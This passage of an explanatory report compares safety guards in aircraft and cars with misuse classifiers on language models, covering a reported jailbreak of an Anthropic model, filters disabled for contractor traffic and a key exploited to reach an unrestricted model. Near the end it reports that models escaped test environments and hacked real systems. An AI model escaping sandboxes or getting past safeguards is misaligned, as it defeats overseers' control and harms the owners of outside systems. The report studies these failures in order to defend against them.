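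To get past a formally specified guard, an attacker usually needs access to something other than the proposals, such as a sensor, a login or the payment records. This kind of attack is often harder to repeat. Fooling a car's lidar requires being near that car, and a thief who wants money from a particular bank can't get it through a rival bank's weaker guard. But an attacker can exploit a gap in the rule itself repeatedly until someone rewrites the rule. The bank also gets no warning, because the guard allows each of the hundred $500 payments and records no blocks. To notice the theft, the bank has to look for patterns in the payments the guard approved.

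## How have rule-based guards performed in aircraft and cars?

Guards can also fail when nobody is attacking them, and the longest record of such failures comes from aircraft and cars. Auto GCAS has saved at least 12 fighter jets from hitting the ground. A simple rule in the Boeing 737 MAX contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Automatic emergency braking prevents about half of the rear-end crashes that cars would otherwise cause, but it sometimes brakes for no reason. All three follow fixed rules, and their records differ mainly because of the information each rule received and how much control the designers gave it.

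### How Auto GCAS decides that a crash is coming

Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, sets out the steps by which Auto GCAS predicts a collision:

1. Read the aircraft's position and motion from its navigation system, and estimate what it can do from its weight, load and available thrust.
2. Predict the recovery. The aircraft carries on as it is for a short delay, rolls until its wings are level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then climbs in a straight line.
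3. Scan the stored terrain map around the predicted path, divide the scanned area into bands by distance, and keep only the highest point in each band.
4. Compare the path with those heights, allowing for errors in both, and start the recovery at the last moment.

The third step reduces the landscape to a single profile, which is quick to check. The step is also conservative, because it treats a hill at the edge of the scanned area as if it were straight ahead.

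Skoog's team measured the remaining margin in seconds instead of feet, because an aircraft uses up the same height faster in a fast, steep dive than in a slow, shallow descent. In 1.5 seconds, an F-16 loses about 985 feet in a 45-degree dive at 550 knots, but only about 66 feet in a five-degree descent at 300 knots. A fixed height limit that protected the pilot in the steep dive would constantly interrupt a pilot in the shallow descent.

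Auto GCAS's top-ranked requirement is to do no harm, ahead of not interfering with the pilot and preventing collisions. Skoog explains that this means manoeuvring only when it is reasonably certain that doing so won't make things worse. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the developers feared, for example, that if the navigation system failed and gave the wrong attitude, Auto GCAS could roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore monitors the systems it depends on and must not act if one of them has failed. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery, start one by hand or switch the system off.

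This order makes sense because the pilot is nearly always capable of flying the aircraft. When Auto GCAS disengages, a healthy pilot is no worse off than in a jet without it. An unconscious pilot loses their only protection, but that is rare.

The student who fainted over Arizona in May 2016 was less than four seconds from hitting the ground, according to Shapiro in *Point of Recovery*. His instructor, watching from another jet, couldn't tell at first whether the student had woken up or Auto GCAS had acted. They found out after landing, from the recording of the cockpit display. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* explains that the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder on the stick, but the automatic manoeuvre had already begun.

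### Tested, but not proved

The evidence for Auto GCAS comes from simulation and flight tests. Its rule is exact, but the public accounts describe no proof that the system enforces it, so the system doesn't count as verified.

In thorough flight tests, pilots flew an F-16 at a mountain peak in California while control room staff counted down and stood ready to call an abort. The team simulated every run beforehand. Early runs left at least four seconds in which a pilot could still have recovered manually, and later runs reduced this to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds. The plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, and upright and inverted flight. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* describes the final flight, which went through the canyons of the Sierra Nevada at low level to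 look for unwanted recoveries.

Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports more than 2,000, perhaps because of a different counting method. By the rule of 3/n, 1,670 successes suggest with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.18%. This estimate applies only to conditions like those in the tests, with the crew awake and the equipment working.

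An earlier research version had also made more than 2,500 recoveries over 22 years. According to Skoog, it prevented the loss of its test aircraft in 1995.

### Twelve jets and thirteen pilots

The US Air Force began using the system in late 2014. Shapiro counted four saves by May 2016, when more than 600 F-16s had it. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reported in 2021 that the system had saved ten aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's undated page lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli arm said the system had saved at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

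The count therefore reached ten in the first six years and rose by only two in the next six. Pilots may be getting into trouble less often, or the company may not have updated its figures.

Each save is fairly convincing evidence that the system prevented a crash, because the aircraft records every recovery and the system is meant to act only after an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Some of the pilots might have recovered by themselves in the last second and a half, but probably not many. The Air Force had expected the system to save ten lives over the F-16's remaining service, and it has already saved more.

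The saves are harder to turn into a success rate. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims that the system can prevent 98% of the F-16 deaths that happen when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes cause 75% of all F-16 pilot deaths. Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at the laboratory, says the system has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 models that have it. But the laboratory helped develop the system, and the public accounts don't give the figures needed to check the claim: how many hours the equipped jets have flown, how often the system pulled up unnecessarily, how often it failed to act and how often pilots had switched it off.

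The Air Force shelved Auto GCAS in the 1990s because of an analysis of past accidents. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the analysis and found that it counted accidents without comparing them with hours flown. After adding the flying hours, he could show that most deaths in fighters and attack aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or couldn't react at all. The published counts of saves also need to be compared with hours flown.

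Asia Times reported around 2020 that ground-collision avoidance software had not yet prevented a crash on the Air Force's version of the F-35, although 92% of those jets had it. The F-35 programme office expects the software to prevent more than 26 ground collisions over the fleet's lifetime.

### The jets that went without

Several air forces are still waiting for Auto GCAS. After a Taiwanese F-16V crashed into the sea in January 2026, Taiwan asked the US Air Force to speed up installation. The two countries were still testing new flight-control software in October, according to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* (2026) reports that the US Navy plans to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers.

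A crash in December 2020 shows how much any such guard depends on its inputs. An F-16 pilot became disoriented at night in cloud over Michigan and dived into a forest. According to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021), the jet was at one point at 7,500 feet, descending at 45 degrees and 550 knots. An immediate 7 g pull with the wings level would have used about 2,000 feet of height, so there was still room to recover.

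The jet had no automatic recovery system, but it had an older function that warns the pilot when the height above the ground falls to what a 4 g pull-up would need, plus a buffer. The rule was sound, but the function took the height from a radar altimeter on the aircraft's belly, which can't measure height when the aircraft is at extreme angles. The investigators concluded that the jet was outside the altimeter's range throughout the dive, so the pilot would have had no warning.

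Auto GCAS avoids that weakness because it compares the aircraft's position with a map. But it needs a reliable position, and on this flight the GPS was tracking no satellites and the pilot had been restarting the inertial navigation system. Even if the jet had carried Auto GCAS, the rule against acting on failed equipment might have kept the system from pulling the jet up.

### One sensor and too much authority

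The Boeing 737 MAX had a simpler rule with no such restraint. Its engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward, so at steep angles they produce extra lift and make the nose too easy to raise. Boeing corrected this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and the wing met the air at too steep an angle. It was more a handling aid than a guard, but like a guard it could override the pilot.

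Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was far too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the Lion Air sensor was misaligned by 21 degrees after a faulty repair. In the Ethiopian aircraft, the readings from the left and right sensors differed by 59 degrees.

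The software did what its designers had written. A proof that MCAS enforced its rule would have succeeded, and both aircraft would still have crashed. The investigations in Indonesia and the United States found the causes elsewhere:

- **Inputs.** The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight and never compared them.
- **Authority.** The original design could move the tail by about 0.6 degrees. During development Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speed. If the pilot corrected the movement, MCAS could act again five seconds later, and the Lion Air crew had to counter it more than 20 times.
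- **Assumptions.** Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and respond within about four seconds. Its simulator tests left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off. The airlines' pilots didn't know that MCAS existed until after the first crash, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals.

The assumption about timing mattered because MCAS moved the tail at about 0.27 degrees per second. A pilot who responded in four seconds had about 1.1 degrees to correct, while one who took ten seconds faced the full 2.5. In 2020, a US House committee reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic.

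Maintenance staff also missed the faulty Lion Air sensor, and US investigators criticised Ethiopia's final report for paying too little attention to the crew's response. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flying the same aircraft encountered the same fault, switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely. So pilots could recover, but the design relied on them to do so quickly amid several alarms.

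| | Auto GCAS | MCAS before the crashes | MCAS after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check on inputs | Stands down if a system it needs has failed | None | Compares both sensors and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Limit on its actions | Ends the recovery once the aircraft will clear the ground | Could act repeatedly | Acts once each time the angle becomes too steep, and the pilot can always overcome it |
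| What pilots know | Training covers it, and a display shows when it starts and stops | Not in their manuals | Manuals and training cover it |

The new comparison would have disabled MCAS on both flights that crashed, and it is hardly more complicated than the original rule. In effect, Boeing adopted the principle that Auto GCAS's developers had ranked first, which is that a guard should do nothing when its information is unreliable.

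### When the guard has to recognise what it sees

Auto GCAS looks up the ground on a map, but a car has to detect other cars with cameras, radar or lidar because no map shows where they are. Trained neural networks usually turn the sensor readings into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and a guard then applies its rule to that list. Even if the rule is exact and the proof about it is correct, the guard still depends on a learned classifier for its input.

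In the earlier example of two cars travelling at 20 m/s, the rear car had to stay at least 40.4 metres behind. Suppose the front car is actually travelling at 15 m/s, but the perception software reports 20. The guard still enforces 40.4 metres, although the safe distance is now 51.3. If the front car brakes hard and the rear car responds as slowly and gently as the rule allows, the rear car hits it at 9.4 m/s, or 34 km/h. The table shows how the outcome worsens as the error grows, with the software reporting 20 m/s in every row.

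| True speed of the front car | Safe distance | Distance the guard enforces | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 40.4 m | 40.4 m | No crash |
| 15 m/s | 51.3 m | 40.4 m | 34 km/h |
| 10 m/s | 59.1 m | 40.4 m | 44 km/h |
| Standing still | 65.4 m | 40.4 m | 51 km/h |

Small errors matter too. With these numbers, a gap that is just one metre too short leads to a crash at about 10 km/h.

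As with a tampered sensor, engineers could add a margin if they knew the largest possible error, but nobody can prove such a limit for a trained detector. Its developers can only measure its errors in tests, as with a learned output filter. No margin helps if the detector misses a car altogether, because the guard can't keep a safe distance from a car that the detector hasn't reported.

Radar reduces the problem because it measures closing speed directly, from the change in frequency of the reflected signal. But it also picks up bridges, signs and drain covers. Designers have often made their systems ignore objects that aren't moving, which prevents many false alarms but makes it easier to miss a stationary car. Filtering in the sensor therefore involves the same trade-off between misses and false blocks, before the guard applies any rule.

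### What emergency braking has achieved

Automatic emergency braking is the guard most drivers are likely to have. A simple version divides the distance to the object ahead by the closing speed to get the time left before a collision. A distance of 30 metres and a closing speed of 15 m/s leaves two seconds. The car typically warns the driver first, then brakes if the driver doesn't respond.

Automatic braking in cars, unlike Auto GCAS, is common enough for researchers to compare crash rates with and without it. Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, did this in 2017 using police reports. Cars that combined a warning with automatic braking ran into the vehicle in front 50% less often than the same models without either. A warning alone cut these crashes by only 27%.

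Later results are similar. A partnership between the US government and carmakers has linked crash reports to the equipment on tens of millions of vehicles. In 2025 it reported a 46% reduction in front-to-rear crashes for cars from model years 2015 to 2017, and 52% for those from 2021 to 2023. These studies can't completely separate the effect of the system from the effect of who chooses to buy it, but their estimates agree well.

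The results for pedestrians are weaker, probably in part because people are harder to detect than cars. In a 2022 study, Cicchino found that braking systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced crashes with them by 27% overall, but she found no reduction on dark roads without street lights. The instruction to brake works equally well in the dark, so poor detection is the most likely explanation. The partnership estimated a reduction of only 9% in crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles.

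There is much less evidence about false activations. In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of braking for no apparent reason, six of which mentioned a collision. That is about one complaint for every 6,000 cars, but most drivers who experience a false activation never write to the regulator, so the true rate could be far higher. Like the public accounts of Auto GCAS, the complaints describe individual events and can't be used to calculate a rate.

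Regulators have begun to test both for failures to brake and for false braking. A rule that NHTSA issued in 2024 requires new cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in darkness. It also requires that a car not brake hard for a steel plate in the road or when passing between two parked cars. Without these two false-braking tests, a manufacturer could pass simply by making its system brake more readily, though a car that passes them could still brake for a shadow or a bridge.

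### The guard that Uber switched off

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was driving itself with a safety operator behind the wheel. It was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, but Uber's software disabled that braking whenever the car was driving itself, partly because Uber's and Volvo's radars could interfere with each other.

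The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Uber's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 miles per hour. Braking at 7 m/s² could have stopped it in under 30 metres. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

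The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before emergency braking so that it wouldn't react to false alarms, and by then it was too late to prevent the crash. The operator was supposed to be the last line of control, but she had been watching a video on her phone.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own braking switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and a simulation is weaker evidence than a road test, but the Board considered the result important enough to include. After the crash, Uber changed the radar frequencies so that Volvo's braking could stay on while Uber's software was driving.

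Uber had a reason for the delay, since a car that brakes hard at every uncertain detection is also dangerous. But it had no separate check for when its main software was wrong. Volvo's system didn't share the faults in Uber's software, though it might not have classified a woman with a bicycle any better. A guard that uses the same list of objects as the system it checks will repeat that system's mistakes about what is on the road.

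### A classical system beside a learned one

Some carmakers now install two complete driving systems in one vehicle. NVIDIA says its DRIVE AV software, which debuts in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, has two "stacks", each a full set of programs that turns sensor readings into driving decisions. One is an end-to-end neural network that learns to turn sensor data directly into a path for the car. The other is a more traditional stack with separate perception and planning, which NVIDIA calls safety-certified.

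In the CLA, the system offers what NVIDIA calls Level 2++ driving. The industry added the plus signs to the official Level 2, where the car can steer and control its speed but a person must supervise it constantly. NVIDIA intends to extend the same design to Level 4, where the car needs no human supervision within a defined area or set of conditions.

This resembles a Simplex design, with the end-to-end model as the untrusted controller and the classical stack as the part that engineers can examine. The arrangement may work well, but so far the evidence for it is the company's own description, which says that the software "automatically prevents collisions" through emergency braking and evasive steering. NVIDIA gives no crash rates and does not report how often the two stacks disagree or how often one corrects the other.

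Safety certification in the car industry also mostly covers how engineers developed the software and how it handles hardware faults, so it doesn't prove that the car will detect every pedestrian. A traditional stack usually relies on trained networks to recognise objects too, so both stacks could miss the same one. If each missed one hazard in 10,000 and their misses were independent, both would miss only one in 100 million. But if half of the first stack's misses came from fog or glare that also made the second miss the hazard, both would miss at least one in 20,000. Developers therefore need to measure how often the stacks fail together as well as how often each one fails.

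### Developers who let the network drive

Tesla and the British company Wayve rely mainly on learned driving. In 2024 Tesla replaced most of the hand-written driving code in its supervised system with neural networks trained on video of people driving. Supporters of this approach argue that nobody can write enough rules for real roads. A police officer may wave cars through a red light, or a parked lorry may force everyone over a solid line. Reducing a scene to a list of objects also leaves out useful clues, such as a pedestrian glancing at their phone, which an end-to-end network could learn to use.

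The Uber crash supports part of this argument. The software failed partly because its hand-written rules did not cover pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the training data for a network trained on enough city driving would probably have included many of them. But the crash also supports the case for a separate guard, because a simple braking system the manufacturer had already installed would probably have prevented the death. A developer can accept both points and put a simple guard around a learned driving system.

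Crash data can't yet show how much such a guard adds, partly because deaths are too rare. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers, who caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Less serious crashes are more common, so their rates can be compared sooner. In a 2025 study covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver, researchers at Waymo, which runs robotaxis, found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had on similar roads.

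Those results are impressive and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, although the researchers were Waymo's own. They show that the whole system does well in the cities where it operates, but not which part is responsible. Waymo's cars combine learned models with lidar, radar, detailed maps and a separate check on each planned path, so the same results could support either side of the argument.

Tesla's figures raise a different problem, because a person supervises the system in most of its cars. If the driver corrects a mistake in time to prevent a crash, the mileage still counts in the software's favour. Tesla's cars are also newer than the average American car, and its drivers may choose easier roads when they use the system. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into nearly 2.9 million Teslas after reports that the system had run red lights and driven on the wrong side of the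 road. These reports don't give a rate either, for the same reason as the complaints about Hondas.

To measure what a guard contributes, developers would have to record every intervention and work out what would have happened without it. Investigators can do this for Auto GCAS, because a diving jet's path is easy to project for a few more seconds. It is harder in traffic, where another driver might have swerved or braked. Developers could also install a guard in some cars that only logs when it would have braked. This would show how often it would brake unnecessarily, but developers would be letting crashes happen that the guard had correctly predicted.

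## How have guards on language models performed in service?

Filters on language models have a much shorter service record than Auto GCAS, and the best-documented cases come from one developer, Anthropic. In June 2026, a reported way to bypass its filters led the US government to restrict two of its models three days after launch. Two months later, the company disclosed that for eleven months its biological-weapons filters had not run on traffic from about 50,000 people. This second failure was probably more serious, although it involved no attack.

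### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers to detect high-risk requests, such as those about hacking or biology. When the classifiers detected one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered instead, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

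This is less disruptive than cutting an answer short, and it resembles a Simplex guard's switch to a backup controller. But nobody has verified Opus 4.8, which is safer only because it is less capable.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department's letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access the models. The law firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

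Code could enforce such a rule exactly if it had each user's nationality. Anthropic had no reliable way to check that in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department issues its order, and Anthropic suspends both models |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
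| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with an additional classifier |

### How serious was the bypass?

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026) recounts that an official told Axios the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and the company had declined. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined it, so outsiders could not easily judge how much weight officials gave to the bypass.

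Anthropic considered the bypass minor. The Amazon researchers had used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. IT Brief UK reported that Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed that a narrow potential jailbreak justified it. Anthropic also said that perfect resistance to jailbreaks does not seem possible today, in a statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic shuts down Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

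Anthropic's argument also relies on what it calls a safety margin. The company sets the classifiers to block clearly dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, and a margin of requests that are probably harmless, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only the margin. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says the bypasses reported by the end of June reached only the margin or, at worst, some ambiguous requests.

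The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report added little danger. It is weaker evidence about whether a skilled attacker could have extended the method to more harmful requests, which would also matter to a government worried about foreign intelligence services. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the repair. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The department's order therefore looks more like a response to uncertainty than to a demonstrated danger.

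Part of the problem was that the industry had no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take the attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- For how many different harmful tasks does it work?
- How much skill and effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
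- How easily can someone find or obtain the method?

The Amazon method would score low on the first question because a small, older model could produce the same demonstration. A scale like this would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June, but the developer's answer to the second question would still depend on how thoroughly it had searched.

### How quickly can a developer repair a filter?

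Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers only this one known method, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles variations on it.

The repair was fast by the standards of other safety systems. The government lifted its controls 18 days after imposing them, while US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months. Anthropic runs the model on servers it controls or rents, so a new classifier protects every user at once. Developers also need records of what went wrong. Anthropic requires 30-day retention of customer data for Fable 5, partly to study jailbreaks, and IT Brief UK reports that the company accepts a commercial cost for this.

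Because it was developed quickly, however, the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A developer under pressure can block a new method quickly by blocking everything that looks like it, but separating harmful cases from harmless ones takes longer.

A developer also has to learn of a weakness before it can fix it. Anthropic has opened a reward programme for people who find hacking-related jailbreaks in Fable 5 and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its own searches may not be enough. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August risk report, thezvi (2026) concludes that the UK's AI Security Institute finds new jailbreaks much more effectively than Anthropic's other sources do.

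### What the false blocks cost

*Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a blog post, reports that Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested in December 2025 refused 0.05% of traffic. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a session can contain many exchanges and Fable 5's safeguards cover more subjects, but the difference is still large.

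Because harmful sessions are rare, nearly all of these triggers must come from other requests. Some of these are ambiguous requests that Anthropic means to block, such as searching for vulnerabilities, which could serve defence or attack. The fallback makes each mistake less disruptive because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. This helps someone with a simple question more than someone who needs the best model available.

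The guards hindered biologists most. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Even experts find it hard to separate harmful biology from beneficial work. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic's alternative was to withhold the model from everyone, including programmers, for weeks or months while it improved the classifier.

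On 7 August, about two months after the launch, Anthropic introduced a more precise classifier. Its developers had rewritten the list of rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier on new examples. In the company's tests, fallbacks on biology queries fell by about 85%. People are now interrupted far less often when they ask Fable 5 to explain a lab result or help with biology homework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model (Claude Opus 5 by the time of the update), so professional researchers gained much less. A separate programme gives verified life scientists more permissive safeguards on some other Claude models.

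Anthropic says the new version still generally triggers on harmful and ambiguous research questions. But the company published no miss rate alongside the 85% figure, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from more accurate classification and how much from a more lenient threshold.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic disclosed a different kind of failure in its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. The company pays people through outside vendors to talk to its models and rate the answers. Its blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when it first deployed models with them, until April 2026. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

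A configuration flag intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer received an alert. Volvo's emergency braking was also off when Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, but Uber had disabled it on purpose and knew it was off.

The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could have stopped a would-be attacker. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. A red-teaming job would have been especially useful to an attacker, because asking dangerous questions is part of the work.

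After learning of the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people had sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming and 62 did not.

The count of 62, small beside 133 million exchanges, includes only what Sonnet 5 recognised, so someone who disguised their questions well could have escaped the review. The review also came too late to stop any answer. According to thezvi, Anthropic still rated the overall biological risk as low but not negligible, and worried mainly that similar mistakes might exist elsewhere.

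No improvement in the classifier would have helped, because a filter can't catch what never reaches it. If a share c of all violations passes through a filter with miss rate m, the miss rate of the whole system is

1 − c(1 − m).

| Share of violations that reach the filter | Filter misses 5% | Filter misses 1% | Filter misses none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| 99% | 6% | 2% | 1% |
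| 90% | 14.5% | 10.9% | 10% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A perfect filter that covers 90% of traffic misses twice as much as an ordinary filter that covers all of it. The contractors' traffic had no coverage. The calculation also understates the risk from attackers, because anyone who learns of an unguarded route will use it, and none of that person's requests will then be covered.

A benchmark can't detect this problem, because the testers send every example through the filter. A developer can detect it with a simple routine check: regularly send a harmless test message, which the filter is trained to block, through every route that real users take, and raise an alarm if the message gets through. A daily check on the contractors' platforms would have found the disabled filter within a day. The same check would work equally well for a formally specified guard, which a stray flag can turn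 off just as easily.

The same risk report also describes a small number of contractors who got around the filters by exploiting a weakness to obtain a key for an earlier model, Mythos Preview. With the key, they could hold unrestricted conversations with the model. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. In thezvi's view, someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak.

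### Test environments with internet access

Hard boundaries around software agents have also failed in service. In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies turned out to have left their internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems while pursuing their goals, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). At Anthropic, misconfiguration was a large part of the problem. Some test environments had unintended internet access, and a rule that forbids outside connections doesn't work if the software meant to enforce it is set up wrongly.

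Anthropic found these failures in two searches. It first reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported three incidents. Rep. Casar's office wrote to ask which models and period the review covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there had been no other incidents. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a later, much larger search had identified four hacking tests in which models had reached the open internet. The same outside partner had built all four, so one supplier's error can affect several tests at once, much as one flag affected every contractor.

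### Misses that leave no record

A filter's log contains the requests it blocked, including false alarms, but not the harmful requests it judged harmless. Users complain about false blocks, while an attacker who gets a useful answer has no reason to report it. A developer who looks only at complaints and blocks will therefore tend to think the filter is too strict.

To find what a guard misses, someone has to use a different method to examine the traffic it allowed. Claude's self-assessments do this. Zhang and colleagues say these assessments revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and that the company used the results to improve its other classifiers.

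Comparing what two detectors caught can also give a rough estimate of how many violations both missed. Suppose a filter catches 80 violations, a later review catches 60, and 48 are on both lists. The filter caught 48 of the review's 60, or 80%. If it also caught 80% of all violations, there were 100 in total. The two lists together contain 92, so both missed about eight. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations.

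The method assumes that the detectors make independent mistakes. If both detectors miss violations disguised in a certain way, those violations appear on neither list, and the estimate is too low. This is a concern when both detectors are language models from the same company. For the contractors' traffic, Anthropic had only the later review, so it could not make even this rough calculation.

Investigations of actual misuse provide other evidence. In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which attackers it suspected were state-sponsored used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. Zhang and colleagues report that criminal groups and hacktivists now run similar campaigns. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, nearly all involving Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The one case involving a Fable or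 Mythos model was distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train another model.

This is consistent with strong safeguards on Fable 5, but there are other explanations. The public could use Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months. Attackers may have preferred models that had weaker filters and were good enough for their purposes. Some misuse of Fable 5 may also have gone unnoticed.

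Much of the evidence in these cases exists because Anthropic looked for its own failures and published them, including some that, as thezvi points out, it did not have to disclose. A company that kept no logs, or never reread them, would have fewer failures to report, so these cases do not show that Anthropic's filters fail more often than OpenAI's or Google's.

### Waiting for a better filter

In June, Anthropic released a model with an overcautious filter and improved the filter afterwards. On 30 November, however, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models, its most capable ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. The pause delayed some launches. CyberScoop quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require.

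*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the release pause, which was due to the quality of the filters. The essay also covered a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident prompted the training delay.

A filter with an unchanged miss rate can fall below the required standard if a new model makes each successful misuse more harmful. The expected harm from misuse is roughly the number of attempts times the miss rate times the harm per success, so if a new model doubles the harm per success, the filter has to halve its miss rate to keep the expected harm the same. Anthropic could have widened the safety margin again instead of waiting. But a wider margin sends more requests to an older model, and those requests don't benefit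 from the new one, so a very wide margin removes much of the point of a release.

Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited the model's use while the company strengthened its monitoring and controls. These steps address a risk that a filter on public traffic can't, because the contractors' exchanges and the faulty test environments were both outside the public service.

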